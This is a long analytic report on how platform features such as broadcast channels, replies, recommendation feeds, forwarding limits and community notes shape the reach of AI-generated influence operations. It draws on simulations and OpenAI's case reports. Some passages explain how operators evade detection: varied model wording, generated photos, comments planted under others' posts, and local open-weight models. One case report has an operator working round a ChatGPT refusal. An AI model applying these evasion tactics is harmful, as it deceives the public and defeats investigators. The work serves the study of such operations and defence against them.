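# How platform design affects the spread of AI-generated influence operations

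## Influence operations, generative AI and the platform features that matter

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Government agencies, political parties, public relations firms and groups of volunteers can all run them. The usual tool is the inauthentic account, which misrepresents who runs it. For example, an account may claim to belong to a mother of two from Ohio when its posts are written in an office in another country or generated by a program. An operation can also achieve a good deal with true stories, as long as readers are misled about who is telling them and why.

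Definitions of influence operations differ mainly over who counts as an operator. A 2021 framework from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, covers only geopolitical operations that a state coordinates or supports. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* includes any effort to influence political debate or decision-making that relies at least partly on covert activity. The wider definition is better suited to studying platforms, because a feed treats a fake account the same way whether a ministry or a marketing firm pays for it.

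### What generative AI adds

AI-generated propaganda is text, images, audio or video made with generative AI and used in an influence operation. Before language models, an operation had to pay people who could write Polish to produce a thousand comments in Polish. Now one operator can generate them with a model and have them in Czech and Hungarian a few minutes later, with few of the grammatical mistakes that used to give foreign writers away.

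Generative AI may help influence operations more by varying their wording than by increasing their volume. Older networks often posted the same text from hundreds of accounts, and investigators found them by searching for that text. A language model can phrase the same claim differently each time, once as a student and once as a retired soldier, so the search finds less. Image generators can produce profile photos that appear nowhere else on the web, so investigators can no longer expose these accounts by finding the original of a stolen photo. Voice cloning can use a short recording of a politician to produce audio of them saying things they never said.

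All of this makes content cheaper to produce, but its audience depends on the platform, and platforms can set different rules for AI content. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reported on 2 December that Facebook was changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI-generated content. People who hide their identity have little reason to label their work honestly, so the effect on influence operations will depend on how well Facebook can recognise such content itself.

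### Four routes from a post to a reader

A design feature is something a platform lets users do or prevents them from doing, such as replying or forwarding. Researchers also call this an "affordance". The features that matter most here determine how a post gets from its author to a stranger.

A broadcast channel is a feed in a messaging app where only administrators can post. Readers find the channel through a search or a link and subscribe to receive each new post. Unless the app lets readers reply publicly beneath a post, subscribers cannot tell whether anyone else objected. Posts spread beyond the channel mainly when subscribers or administrators of other channels forward them to other chats, where people who never subscribed may read them.

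In a group, many or all members can post. Messages and replies go to everyone in the chat, so a correction reaches roughly the same people as the falsehood, provided they are still reading. An operator must first join a group through a public link or an invitation, or create one and recruit members. Telegram currently limits its large groups to about 200,000 members, but an administrator can convert one into a "gigagroup", which has no member limit and is effectively a broadcast channel, since only administrators can post.

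X and Facebook were built around a third arrangement, the follower network, in which an account's followers see its posts and can repost them to their own followers. How far a post spreads depends far more on who reposts it than on how many accounts do. Fifty fake accounts whose only followers are one another can repost it all day without reaching anyone else, while a single repost by a journalist with half a million followers can bring it to a large audience.

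A recommendation feed is a stream of posts chosen by the platform's algorithm, including posts from accounts the user does not follow. TikTok's "For You" page is the best-known example. Typically, the platform shows a new video to a modest number of users whose past behaviour suggests an interest, records whether they watch to the end or comment, and widens the audience if they do. A new account can therefore reach a large audience without having any followers. This process also gives operators a reason to fake early engagement, since the algorithm may treat a burst of fake likes as real interest.

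Most apps now mix these routes, and the mix changes. In the most recent example, Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, presented an algorithmic news feed on 2 December 2026, open at first only to paying Premium users. Meduza's *Telegram launches algorithmic news feed with channel recommendations for Premium users* (2026) describes a "News" button that leads to two tabs, "For You" and "Added". "Added" shows posts from channels the user has subscribed to, newest first. "For You" also recommends other channels and isn't in chronological order. Meduza's *Unsubscribing from a Telegram channel now takes two steps* explains that posts from any public channel can appear there. Nobody outside the company knows how much a channel's size affects its chances of appearing. Until now, a Telegram channel had to gain readers through links, searches and forwards. If the feed opens to everyone, it could show an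 operation's channel to people who have never heard of it, but the feature is only a few days old and nobody can yet say how often that will happen.

### How Telegram channels and WhatsApp Channels work

Two errors about these services recur, and both affect how one reads the research.

Administrators decide whether a Telegram channel allows replies, and some channels don't. Telegram announced comments in September 2020 in *Search Filters, Anonymous Admins, Channel Comments and More*, and its developer page *Discussion groups* describes how they work. The administrator links a group to the channel, and Telegram automatically copies every channel post into that group. The comments under a post are the thread of messages beneath its copy. Readers can comment without joining the group unless the administrator requires membership. The administrator can close comments on a single post by deleting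 its copy from the group.

The administrator of a Telegram channel, who has the most to lose from a correction, controls whether readers can post one publicly. A study that treats Telegram channels as a single type will mix channels where hundreds of readers argue with channels where readers cannot comment. Comments also let operators use inauthentic accounts to post beneath someone else's popular channel without running one themselves. Telegram also supports direct messages to channels, as its *Monoforum* describes. Readers can use these to complain to the administrator, but other readers do not see the complaint.

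Telegram's new feed of recommended posts widens a post's audience, but that audience cannot respond within the feed. Karpenko (2026), in *В Telegram появилась отдельная вкладка с рекомендованными публикациями*, written for the Russian state outlet Vesti, notes that users have to open the original post before they can comment, react or share.

It is also wrong to say that Telegram channels use end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and recipients, not the platform, can read a message. According to Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined*, ordinary "cloud chats" have client-server encryption, which protects a message on its way between the phone and Telegram's servers. Only "Secret Chats" have end-to-end encryption. *Telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024), a post on a cryptography blog, reports that starting one in the iPhone app takes at least four taps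 and works only if the other person is online. The confusion is widespread enough that the digital rights group EFF (2022) amended its own post about Telegram to clarify that channels and groups lack full end-to-end encryption.

People can easily make the same mistake about WhatsApp Channels. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages and calls end to end by default, and people assume that this protection covers everything in the app. When WhatsApp announced Channels in June 2023, it said they would not be end-to-end encrypted by default because their purpose is to reach a wide audience. It described them as a one-way broadcast tool, with a searchable directory and up to 30 days of stored history.

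Followers of a WhatsApp channel can react to updates with emoji and see the total number of reactions. They can also forward an update unless the administrator blocks forwarding. Meta's *WhatsApp Channels Are Going Global* (2023) explains that every forwarded update carries a link back to the channel, so forwarding one to a family group also invites its members to subscribe. Only administrators can write replies, so a follower who spots a fake cannot tell the rest of the audience. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks test versions of the app, describes a feature that lets administrators answer their own updates in *WhatsApp is rolling out a channel reply feature for admins on iOS*. In 2025 the site found a question feature in development that would let followers write back, but its *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.21.4* reports that other followers would not see the answers.

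WhatsApp is making broadcast channels less separate from private chats. It first put channels in a different tab from messages by friends and family. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp will move channels to the Chats tab* (2026) reports a test that places them in the main chat list, and WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out Channel Status to more channels* (2026) describes short-lived channel posts that followers can reshare to their own status. Both changes could increase the number of people who see channel content, but neither gives followers a way to reply.

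### Who can correct a post, and where

A corrective mechanism is any feature or service that tells readers a post is false or misleading. The simplest is an ordinary reply. X also has Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections, and it shows a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This threshold keeps out partisan notes but reduces coverage. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a count by the ratings company NewsGuard in which 93.1% of false claims about the US midterms had no note. Meta has also replaced professional fact-checkers in the US with notes, and *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) points out that the 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since that change.

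Telegram has a less familiar mechanism, a fact-check that its apps can display with a message. Independent fact-checkers write these once Telegram has enabled the function for them, according to Telegram's *Fact checks*. Each one carries a country code, so Telegram can show it only to users in that country. It is hard to tell how often this happens. In July 2025 Durov said that Telegram had put a denial label under channel posts claiming that the app was leaving Russia, according to *Durov dismisses reports that Telegram leaves Russia as fake news*, from the Russian state news agency TASS. Because that rumour was about Telegram itself, the case is weak evidence of whether an ordinary political fake would get a label.

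The platform cannot read messages in an encrypted group, so it cannot check a claim and attach a note. Instead, fact-checkers run tiplines, which are messaging numbers where users can forward suspect messages. The answer goes to the person who asked, and the rest of the group sees it only if that person shares it.

The table is current as of early December 2026. The encryption column covers only the posts and chats named in each row, not the separate private messaging that several of these companies also offer.

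| Platform | Who can post | Can readers reply publicly? | How content travels | Does a feed recommend posts? | End-to-end encryption? | Corrective mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram channels | Administrators | Only if administrators attach a discussion group | Subscriptions, forwarding, links, search | Yes, since 2 December 2026, for Premium users | No | Comments where open; fact-check labels by country |
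| Telegram groups | Members, unless administrators restrict posting | Yes, where members can post | Membership, forwarding, invitation links | No; the new feed draws on channels | No | Replies from members |
| WhatsApp groups | Members, unless administrators restrict posting | Yes, where members can post | Forwarding, to five chats at most and to one for much-forwarded messages | No | Yes, by default | Replies from members; tiplines |
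| WhatsApp Channels | Administrators | No; emoji reactions only | Directory, links, forwards that link back, reshared status posts | No; users search a directory of channels | No, not by default | No public replies or notes under updates |
| X | Any account | Yes, unless the author limits replies | Followers, reposts, quotes, feed | Yes | No | Replies; Community Notes |
| TikTok | Any account | Yes, unless the creator closes comments | Mainly the feed; also shares and search | Yes | No | Comments; "Footnotes" by users, in the US from 2025 |
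| YouTube | Any account with a channel | Yes, unless the creator closes comments | Recommendations, search, subscriptions, links | Yes | No | Comments; information panels; viewer notes, on trial in the US from 2024 |
| Facebook | Any account or page; members in groups | Usually, though authors can limit comments | Friends and followers, groups, shares, feed | Yes | No | Comments; Community Notes in the US, on test in 16 Latin American countries |

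The WhatsApp row lists two forwarding limits. WhatsApp set the five-chat limit for all users in a January 2019 update to *More changes to forwarding* (2018), and later added the one-chat limit for messages that people have already forwarded many times.

### Output, reach and persuasion

Reports on influence operations often conflate output, reach and persuasion. Output is how much an operation posts, reach is the number of real people who see a piece of content, and persuasion is a change in what those people think or do. Neither output nor reach measures persuasion. Generative AI most directly affects output, while platform design features mostly affect reach.

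Platforms publish counters, which don't cleanly measure any of the three. A subscriber count records how many accounts subscribed, but some of those accounts may have been bought or may belong to people who stopped reading long ago. The Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Как новостная лента Telegram повлияет на просмотры каналов* (2026) suggests that Telegram's new feed may win back attention for channels with a "sleeping audience" while making new subscribers harder to attract. If that is right, views and subscriptions will start to move in opposite directions on the same channel.

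Views come closer to measuring reach, but they don't measure how many people read a post. One person may account for several views, a program may account for many more, and a user who scrolls past in half a second may count the same as one who reads to the end. Likes are an even weaker measure, because people mostly like what they already agree with and operators can buy likes in bulk. But on a platform with a recommendation feed, a fake like may lead the algorithm to show the post to more people.

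Invented figures make the gaps visible. Suppose a channel publishes 300 posts in a month and has 40,000 subscribers. A typical post gets 3,000 views and 90 likes. After removing automated views and repeat visits, an investigator estimates that 1,800 people saw a post claiming that the government will ration heating fuel. A survey finds that 20% of them believe the claim. That still does not mean that the post persuaded 360 people, because some would have believed it anyway. The calculation needs a comparison:

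people persuaded = reach × (share who believe after seeing the post − share who would have believed without it)

If 18% of otherwise similar people who never saw the post also believe the claim, the effect is two percentage points, or 36 people. Researchers call the second share in the formula the counterfactual. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the post, so experiments estimate it by showing the post to a random half of the participants. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, argues that digital influence can only be assessed rigorously as a change in behaviour against a counterfactual, and that platform metrics are useful only insofar as they help to estimate that change. This seems right as a standard for claims about persuasion, but it would be too strict as a standard for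 all research on the subject, because how many people saw something is worth knowing in its own right and is often all that anyone can find out.

The same confusion affects corrections. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) examines the figures Meta gave for its American programme: more than 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million people who saw a note in July. The number of contributors resembles a subscriber count, and Mündges calculates that it amounts to 0.036 published notes per contributor. The other two figures measure output and reach, so it remains unclear whether a note led anyone to doubt the post above it.

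Even reach can be hard to measure after an operation. According to Meta's *Guide to WhatsApp channel update data*, approved researchers can access only the last 30 days of channel updates, so an investigator who learns of an operation two months late cannot get its early posts from that source.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually have to judge an operation within days, without a survey and without knowing what the people behind it wanted. Ben Nimmo, then at the network analysis firm Graphika, devised a scale for this situation. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread beyond their own accounts, using only evidence that outsiders can observe and check. The lower categories depend on whether the content stays on one platform and whether it stays in one community. The examples below follow the invented fuel-rationing story.

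- **Category One:** one community on one platform. Fake accounts post the story in a Facebook group for pensioners' rights, and only people in that circle share it.
- **Category Two:** either one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform. The same pensioners carry the story to Telegram and X. Alternatively, it stays on Facebook but also catches on among football supporters and parents.
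- **Category Three:** several communities on several platforms. Pensioners, football supporters and parents now pass it round on Facebook, X and TikTok.
- **Category Four:** mainstream media amplify it. A national newspaper runs the story.
- **Category Five:** a high-profile person, such as a celebrity or a candidate, amplifies it. A party leader brings it up in a televised debate.
- **Category Six:** the operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence. The energy ministry halts fuel exports to calm the public.

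Platform design affects how easily a story moves up the categories. A recommendation feed can show the same video to pensioners and football supporters, which is enough to put it in Category Two even if it stays on one app. A story in a broadcast channel spreads beyond it only if somebody forwards it or a feed picks it up. From Category Four upwards, editors and politicians decide whether a story goes further, and platform design matters only indirectly, by affecting what they notice.

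The categories are ranked, but the steps between them have no fixed size. A video that two million people watch within one TikTok community is in Category One, while a story that a few hundred people share across three apps and several communities is in Category Three. A call for violence puts an operation in Category Six even if hardly anyone reads it. The scale therefore measures how widely content has crossed boundaries, which is related to reach, but not how many people read the content or whether it persuaded them. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in behaviour. This makes the scale practical, but it also means that "impact" here is best read as probable impact.

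*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* finds that the scale works better for operations that seek virality than for those that don't. For example, a forged recording sent to twelve members of a parliamentary committee the night before a vote could matter a great deal, but it would stay at the bottom of the scale unless it visibly changed the vote or reached the press.

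## What models predict about channels, replies and forwarding

Researchers can use a model to run the same influence operation twice, once with replies open and once with them closed, which they can't do on a real platform. The results depend on the assumptions built into the model, so those assumptions need as much attention as the results.

### Broadcast and person-to-person spread

A post can reach 10,000 people through broadcast or person-to-person spread, and the view count is the same either way. In broadcast spread, one source shows the post to all of them directly, as a television station or a large channel does. In person-to-person spread, the source shows it to a few people, who pass it to others, who pass it on again.

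To tell them apart, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, drew the history of each item as a tree that links every account that posted it to the account it probably came from. They then counted the steps between accounts:

structural virality = average number of steps between two accounts in the tree, over all pairs

In a tree of 101 accounts where 100 repost directly from one source, most pairs of accounts are two steps apart and the average distance is 1.98 steps. If each account instead reposts from the one before it, in a single chain, the average is 34 steps.

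The researchers applied this measure to about a billion cases in which someone introduced a video, image, news story or petition to Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The average item received 1.3 posts, including the original, and about 99% of all posts came from the people who introduced the items or from their direct followers. Only about one item in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Even images and videos with 10,000 reposts or more spread mostly by broadcast, with a median structural virality below 3, when the minimum is about 2. Petitions spread through longer chains of people, with a median between 7 and 8. Overall, popularity depended mainly on the size of the largest single broadcast.

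These figures count only reposts, so they leave out followers who read an item without reposting it. They also date from a time when Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, so they are a better guide to follower networks and channels than to TikTok.

### A formula for reach

Suppose V people see a post directly from its source, and each viewer brings in R further viewers on average. R is the fraction of viewers who pass the post on, multiplied by the average number of new people who see it each time. If one viewer in 50 forwards the post to a chat where ten new people read it, R is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2.

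The first V viewers bring in V × R more, who bring in V × R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total settles at a fixed number:

total views = V + VR + VR² + … = V / (1 − R)

If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies. Each round is at least as large as the one before, and growth stops only when few people are left to reach.

The Twitter data suggest that R is usually well below 1. By the same arithmetic, an average of 1.3 posts per item gives an R of about 0.23. Goel and colleagues also simulated spread across a network of 25 million accounts, a few of them with enormous followings, and matched the real data most closely with an R of about 0.5. The simulation still produced occasional huge hits, because an item sometimes reached one of the enormous accounts. In the formula, a repost from such an account is a new and much larger V.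 The match was incomplete, since real hits varied in shape more than simulated ones.

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that 40% of subscribers or followers open a given post.

| Invented case | First viewers (V) | Total views if R = 0.2 | Total views if R = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel with 20,000 subscribers | 8,000 | 10,000 | 13,333 |
| New account with 50 followers | 20 | 25 | 33 |
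| Same new account, if a feed also shows the post to 3,980 strangers | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,667 |

If both operators use a language model and the better writing doubles R from 0.2 to 0.4, the channel gains 3,333 views per post and the new account gains eight. Posting more does not make up for the new account's small following either. A hundred posts bring it 2,500 views, but 2,000 of those come from the same 20 followers, so the posts reach at most 520 different people. To match the channel's 10,000 views per post through sharing alone, the new account would need an R of 0.998.

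So an operation with a small V should gain more from acquiring an audience than from producing more text. It could, for example, buy an established channel or get a large one to forward its posts. Large audiences are scarce. *The Pushshift Telegram Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) covers 27,801 channels and public chats with a median of 864 users and a mean of 9,823, which implies that a few very large channels hold most of the audience. The sample isn't representative of Telegram, because the researchers began with far-right and cryptocurrency channels and followed forwarded messages outwards.

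*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) supports the same conclusion with a more detailed simulation. It added fake accounts to a follower network of about 10,000 real Twitter accounts and measured the average quality of the messages in real users' feeds. Quality fell most when the fake accounts gained real followers. When every real user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, average quality fell to less than half its normal level. Flooding the network with fake posts, or making all of them as appealing as the model allowed, lowered it only to around 70% of normal.

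That ranking depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose. In a community of 10,000, a 10% chance gives each fake account about 1,000 real followers, more than most operations could expect. The researchers tested flooding and appeal on fake accounts that already had about 100 real followers each, so even those weaker effects required some audience. In this model, fake accounts with no real followers are harmless however much they post.

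### How a recommendation feed changes the first audience

The last row of the table shows that feeds matter so much to new accounts because they supply a V that the account has not earned. Some simulations use a simple rule for this. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), which models AI-run influence operations, each simulated user receives up to 100 recommended posts per round, half from accounts the user follows and half from randomly chosen accounts the user does not follow. An unknown account therefore reaches roughly as many non-followers as a famous one.

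In real feeds, a post usually has to do well in a small trial before it is shown more widely. V therefore depends on the content, and being able to make many different posts cheaply helps an operator in a way that it doesn't in a channel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one video in 100 does well enough in its trial to get 4,000 first viewers. An operator who posts one video has a 1% chance of success, while one who posts 100 different videos has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, if the trials are independent. In a channel without a feed, all 100 videos would go to the same subscribers.

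The models therefore predict that generative AI and recommendation feeds reinforce each other, while generative AI adds much less to a small channel. This prediction would fail if platforms recognised and demoted accounts that post many variations on one theme, because each post would no longer be an independent trial.

### When a correction appears

A correction can affect only the views that have not happened yet:

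lifetime reduction = share of spread still to come × cut in that remaining spread

A hypothetical correction that halves all later views would prevent 40% of the total (0.8 × 0.5) if it appeared after 20% of the views had happened, and 5% if it appeared after 90%.

Real corrections often resemble the late case. On X, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) estimates that displaying a note cuts later reposts by 62%. But half of the reposts a post gets in 36 hours arrive within 5.75 hours, and only 13.5% of helpful notes appear by then. A note that appeared at that point would prevent about 31% of reposts. Professional fact-checks are slower. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) examined 63 false narratives on Twitter and found that the median first fact-check came after four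 days, when 79% of the posts were already out. Even if a fact-check at that point had stopped all further posting, it could have prevented only 21% of the posts.

The time available for correction also varies between platforms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. Half of the forwards they traced between these channels came within about two hours of the original post, and only a tenth came after about 22 hours. Sharing continued for longer in the public political WhatsApp groups where de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tracked images for *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*. In Brazil and India, around 40% of shares came more than a day after an image first appeared, and 20% came more than a week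 after.

A correction that takes a day and halves later sharing would therefore prevent less than 5% of the Telegram forwards but about 20% of the WhatsApp shares. Part of this gap arises because the WhatsApp figures include re-uploaded copies of an image, while the Telegram figures cover only formal forwards of a particular post.

The formula assumes that a correction reduces later spread, but a correction could also increase it. If a feed treats many angry replies as a sign of interest, it may show the post to more people. The formula also measures reach, not belief, so it doesn't account for people who saw the post before the correction and still believe it.

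### Two opposite predictions about replies

Replies are the fastest way to correct a false post, because any reader can write one within minutes. False posts should therefore spread more in channels with closed comments, where nobody can object publicly.

Replies limit a post's reach less than they seem to, however. In the invented channel above, with an R of 0.2, 8,000 of the 10,000 views come directly from the channel, and subscribers receive the post regardless of the replies. Even an instant reply that stopped all forwarding would cut total views by only 20%, and many subscribers never open the comments. If replies protect a channel's audience, it must be mainly by changing what subscribers believe about a post they have already seen.

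The opposite prediction is that replies help influence operations by giving them access to someone else's audience. The new account with 50 followers gets 20 direct views for its own post. If it comments under the large channel's post, and 10% of the channel's 8,000 direct viewers open the comments, up to 800 people may see the comment, 40 times as many as see the account's own post. Language models are well suited to this tactic because they can write a comment that fits the post quickly enough for it to appear while people are still reading.

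Both predictions can be right, because they apply to different channels. An operation that runs its own channel has good reason to close the comments, while an operation with no audience benefits when popular channels leave theirs open. A study that compared all channels with open comments to all those without could therefore find no difference, even if replies greatly helped some operations and hurt others. The effect of open comments also depends on moderation, since an honest administrator can delete planted comments and a dishonest one can delete corrections.

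Simulations have not settled how much replies help AI-generated influence operations spread. The most relevant study, *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), ran AI campaigns on a simulated platform with 10,000 ordinary users and 1,000 accounts belonging to the operation. The operation's accounts published posts and then joined conversations that ordinary users could see. About 49% of ordinary users interacted with them in some way. But the researchers did not run a version without comments, so we cannot tell from this figure how much replies contributed. The figure also reflects a very high density of fake accounts, one for every ten ordinary users.

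In the same experiment, a campaign to raise trust in Russia and another to lower trust in public institutions both reached about 49% of users, but the second changed attitudes more. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia rose by 0.13 points more than in matching runs without the operation, while trust in institutions fell by 0.34 points more. Olejnik and colleagues set the rule that turns a viewed post into a change of attitude, using factors such as the user's trust in the source and the number of earlier exposures, so the sizes of these shifts are not evidence of how far real people's attitudes would move.

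### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp began limiting forwards in July 2018, after false rumours about child abductors led to mob killings in India. Fortune (2018) reported a test that allowed users to forward a message to 20 chats at once, or five in India. WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide six months later. It later said that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards by 25%. That figure covers forwards of all kinds, so it does not show whether false rumours spread less.

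De Freitas Melo and colleagues tried to predict the effect on content that spreads easily. They joined public political groups through open invitation links and recorded who belonged to which group around national elections. The data covered 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. They then simulated a message moving through these real membership networks, using a model from epidemiology with three states:

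- **Susceptible:** the user has not received the message.
- **Exposed:** the message has appeared in one of the user's groups, but the user has not shared it.
- **Infected:** the user has shared it with other groups.

Each simulation started with one random user. When a user shared the message, everyone in the receiving groups became exposed and had a set probability of sharing it. The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups per user; 256 was WhatsApp's limit for broadcast lists.

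Lower forwarding limits slowed the message, but it still reached the whole connected network when its content was highly shareable. The paper gives the delay as a factor of ten in its results and up to a factor of 100 in its conclusion, where it compares the five-group limit with the original limit of 256.

This outcome depends largely on the assumption, in the basic version, that nobody loses interest, so a user who ignores the message in one round may still share it many rounds later. Almost any message therefore eventually reaches everyone with a connection to it, and a forwarding limit can only change how long that takes. Groups make containment harder still. At the time, a WhatsApp group could hold 256 people, so five forwards to full groups could expose well over 1,000. A limit of five also restricts only people with more than five groups to send to. Membership was very uneven, with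 some Indian users in more than 300 groups.

The researchers also tested messages with a limited lifetime. With a five-group limit and a 10% chance of sharing, a message had to circulate for about 100 rounds before it reached more than half of the users. Slowing a message can therefore reduce its reach if it expires first. This matters more for a false claim that polling stations have closed early, which is useless the next morning, than for a vaccine rumour that can circulate for months.

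Delay also gives corrections more time to work. Suppose fact-checkers need a day to answer, and their answer halves later sharing. They prevent 5% of the total spread if 90% has already happened by then, but 35% if a forwarding limit has slowed the message so that only 30% has happened. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a limit may be more useful with a working tipline than alone.

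The simulated rule is stricter than WhatsApp's in one way, because it caps the total number of groups each user can send the message to. WhatsApp caps only the number of chats at once, so a determined user can forward the same message again to five more. The simulated rule is also more lenient in one way, because it omits the one-chat limit for messages that people have forwarded many times, which WhatsApp had not yet introduced. The model also leaves out private groups, where most WhatsApp conversations take place, so the authors treat their estimate of spread as a lower bound.

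### AI campaigns in a simulated Telegram

Telegram had no comparable limit when Baumgartner and colleagues collected their data, and 8.1% of the messages were forwards. A model of Telegram therefore has to represent channels that copy from one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built one in which a language model plays 100 channels, each based on the past posts and habits of a real one. Another 20 channels, linked to states, replay their real messages. In each session, the program gives a channel up to 12 recent messages from the state channels and the channels it usually forwards, and the language model decides what to write and which messages to forward.

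The researchers then added channels that promoted invented stories, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid convoys. In one condition, none of the existing channels received the campaign's posts. In the other, each campaign channel was a regular source for five existing channels. They ran each condition twice and measured one simulated week.

In the isolated condition, existing channels could not see the campaign's story and none repeated it. This checked for channels producing similar posts by coincidence. Once the campaign had its small audience, existing channels restated the story in 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other, from 15 channels each time. They forwarded the campaign's posts only two to five times. In a harder version, with vaguer claims in more varied voices, they restated the story 50 and 24 times and never forwarded it. That version had no isolated run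 for comparison, and a vague claim about a new humanitarian corridor is easier to produce by chance.

If real channels behaved this way, counting forwards would miss most of a campaign's spread. Forwarding limits and "forwarded" tags would miss it too, because a restated claim arrives as a new post with no link to its source.

Restating is probably less common on the real Telegram than in the simulation. One language model played all the existing channels and also wrote the campaign, and the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones. They also forwarded the same messages too often, with 3.2% of forwarded messages reaching four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in reality. The number of forwards was low partly because the researchers fixed how often each channel could forward and let the model choose only which messages to forward.

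The researchers also set the campaign's audience as an input. They gave each campaign channel five followers among the existing channels, whereas a real operation would have to win them. TeleTwin has no subscribers, views or reactions, so the restated posts measure only what other channels posted. Whether any of those posts would have reached a large audience depends on the V of the channels that wrote them, which the model does not include.

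## Case reports from AI companies on disrupted operations

Researchers choose the size of an operation's starting audience in a simulation, but real operations have to find their own. Some of the best evidence on how they try comes from the companies whose AI they use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published reports on misuse since early 2024. By June 2026 it had exposed 61 operations, including scams as well as influence operations.

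### How an AI company investigates

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) explains that operators mostly used the company's models after setting up email addresses and social media accounts but before posting anything. OpenAI therefore sees the middle stage of an operation, while email providers can see the earlier stage and social media platforms the later one.

A prompt alone proves little, since a campaign volunteer and a foreign agent may ask for the same tweet in the same words. Investigators therefore look at the behaviour around the request. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator and the creator of the Breakout Scale, listed some of the signs at a recorded event (OpenAI, 2026): the language of the prompts, the user's time zone, the topics, and what users tell the model about themselves. AI agents search for accounts that fit a rough description, and further AI checks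 remove false positives. A human investigator then looks for an innocent explanation for the remaining accounts.

The investigators also search the public internet for text the model produced. An exact match ties a ChatGPT account to a particular post, which is better evidence of AI authorship than outside researchers usually have. But OpenAI has to rely on view counters and press coverage, as outsiders do, to find out how many people saw the post, so its reports give much stronger evidence of what an operation produced than of how many people it reached.

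Operators sometimes expose their internal documents to OpenAI by asking ChatGPT to edit them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

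After OpenAI blocked a 2024 operation that it called "A2Z", the social media accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting and remained inactive throughout the election periods in the EU, the UK and France. A2Z evidently depended on ChatGPT for its output, but its reach was already small, since most of its posts had attracted few or no likes, shares or comments.

### What the investigators miss

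The Takaichi campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. The user reported hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models running on local computers. OpenAI found only traces of the campaign online, such as YouTube videos with no more than four views and a meme with 108. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so more successful posts may have disappeared before OpenAI looked.

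Many operators now use several models, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted as a growing pattern. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made its YouTube videos with other companies' tools. If an operation runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company has a record of its prompts. Careful operators have good reason to do this, so careless operators are probably overrepresented in the published cases.

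OpenAI also cannot search private chats for its models' output. If an operator generates a message and sends it to a family group on WhatsApp, investigators may have the prompt but cannot tell who read the message. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) acknowledges that the company does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. The case reports record likes, replies, press coverage and official denials, but none of these measures persuasion.

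OpenAI also has its own interests. It sells the models, so it benefits from a finding that AI-written text makes little difference. Its June 2026 report concerned a campaign against data centres, which OpenAI wants to build, and CyberScoop pointed out that the company is therefore not neutral. Outsiders can check many of the posts, but they cannot check the prompts or find out which cases OpenAI chose not to publish.

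### Bad Grammar: comments in other people's channels

OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes a Russian operation that tried to reach other people's audiences by commenting on their Telegram posts. The operators used OpenAI's models to debug code for posting automatically on Telegram. They then generated replies to specific posts, in Russian and English, and published them from at least a dozen accounts. The English comments used invented American personas from both sides of politics, who sometimes disagreed with each other under the same post.

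They concentrated on three channels. One was the pro-Russian @Slavyangrad, where many readers presumably already agreed with them. Another was presented as a conservative American veteran's, but Meta had traced it to Iran, so the Russian operation was writing for an audience that an Iranian operation had gathered.

Very few of the comments received any likes or replies. They were usually a minority of the comments under a post, so they did not drown out other opinions. OpenAI put the operation in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. The model of replies in the previous section predicted that a newcomer would gain views by commenting under a large channel's posts. Bad Grammar doesn't refute this, because OpenAI reported reactions to the comments and not views, and several hundred people could have read a comment without responding. But the operation does suggest that access to a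 large channel's readers is not enough to start a conversation with them.

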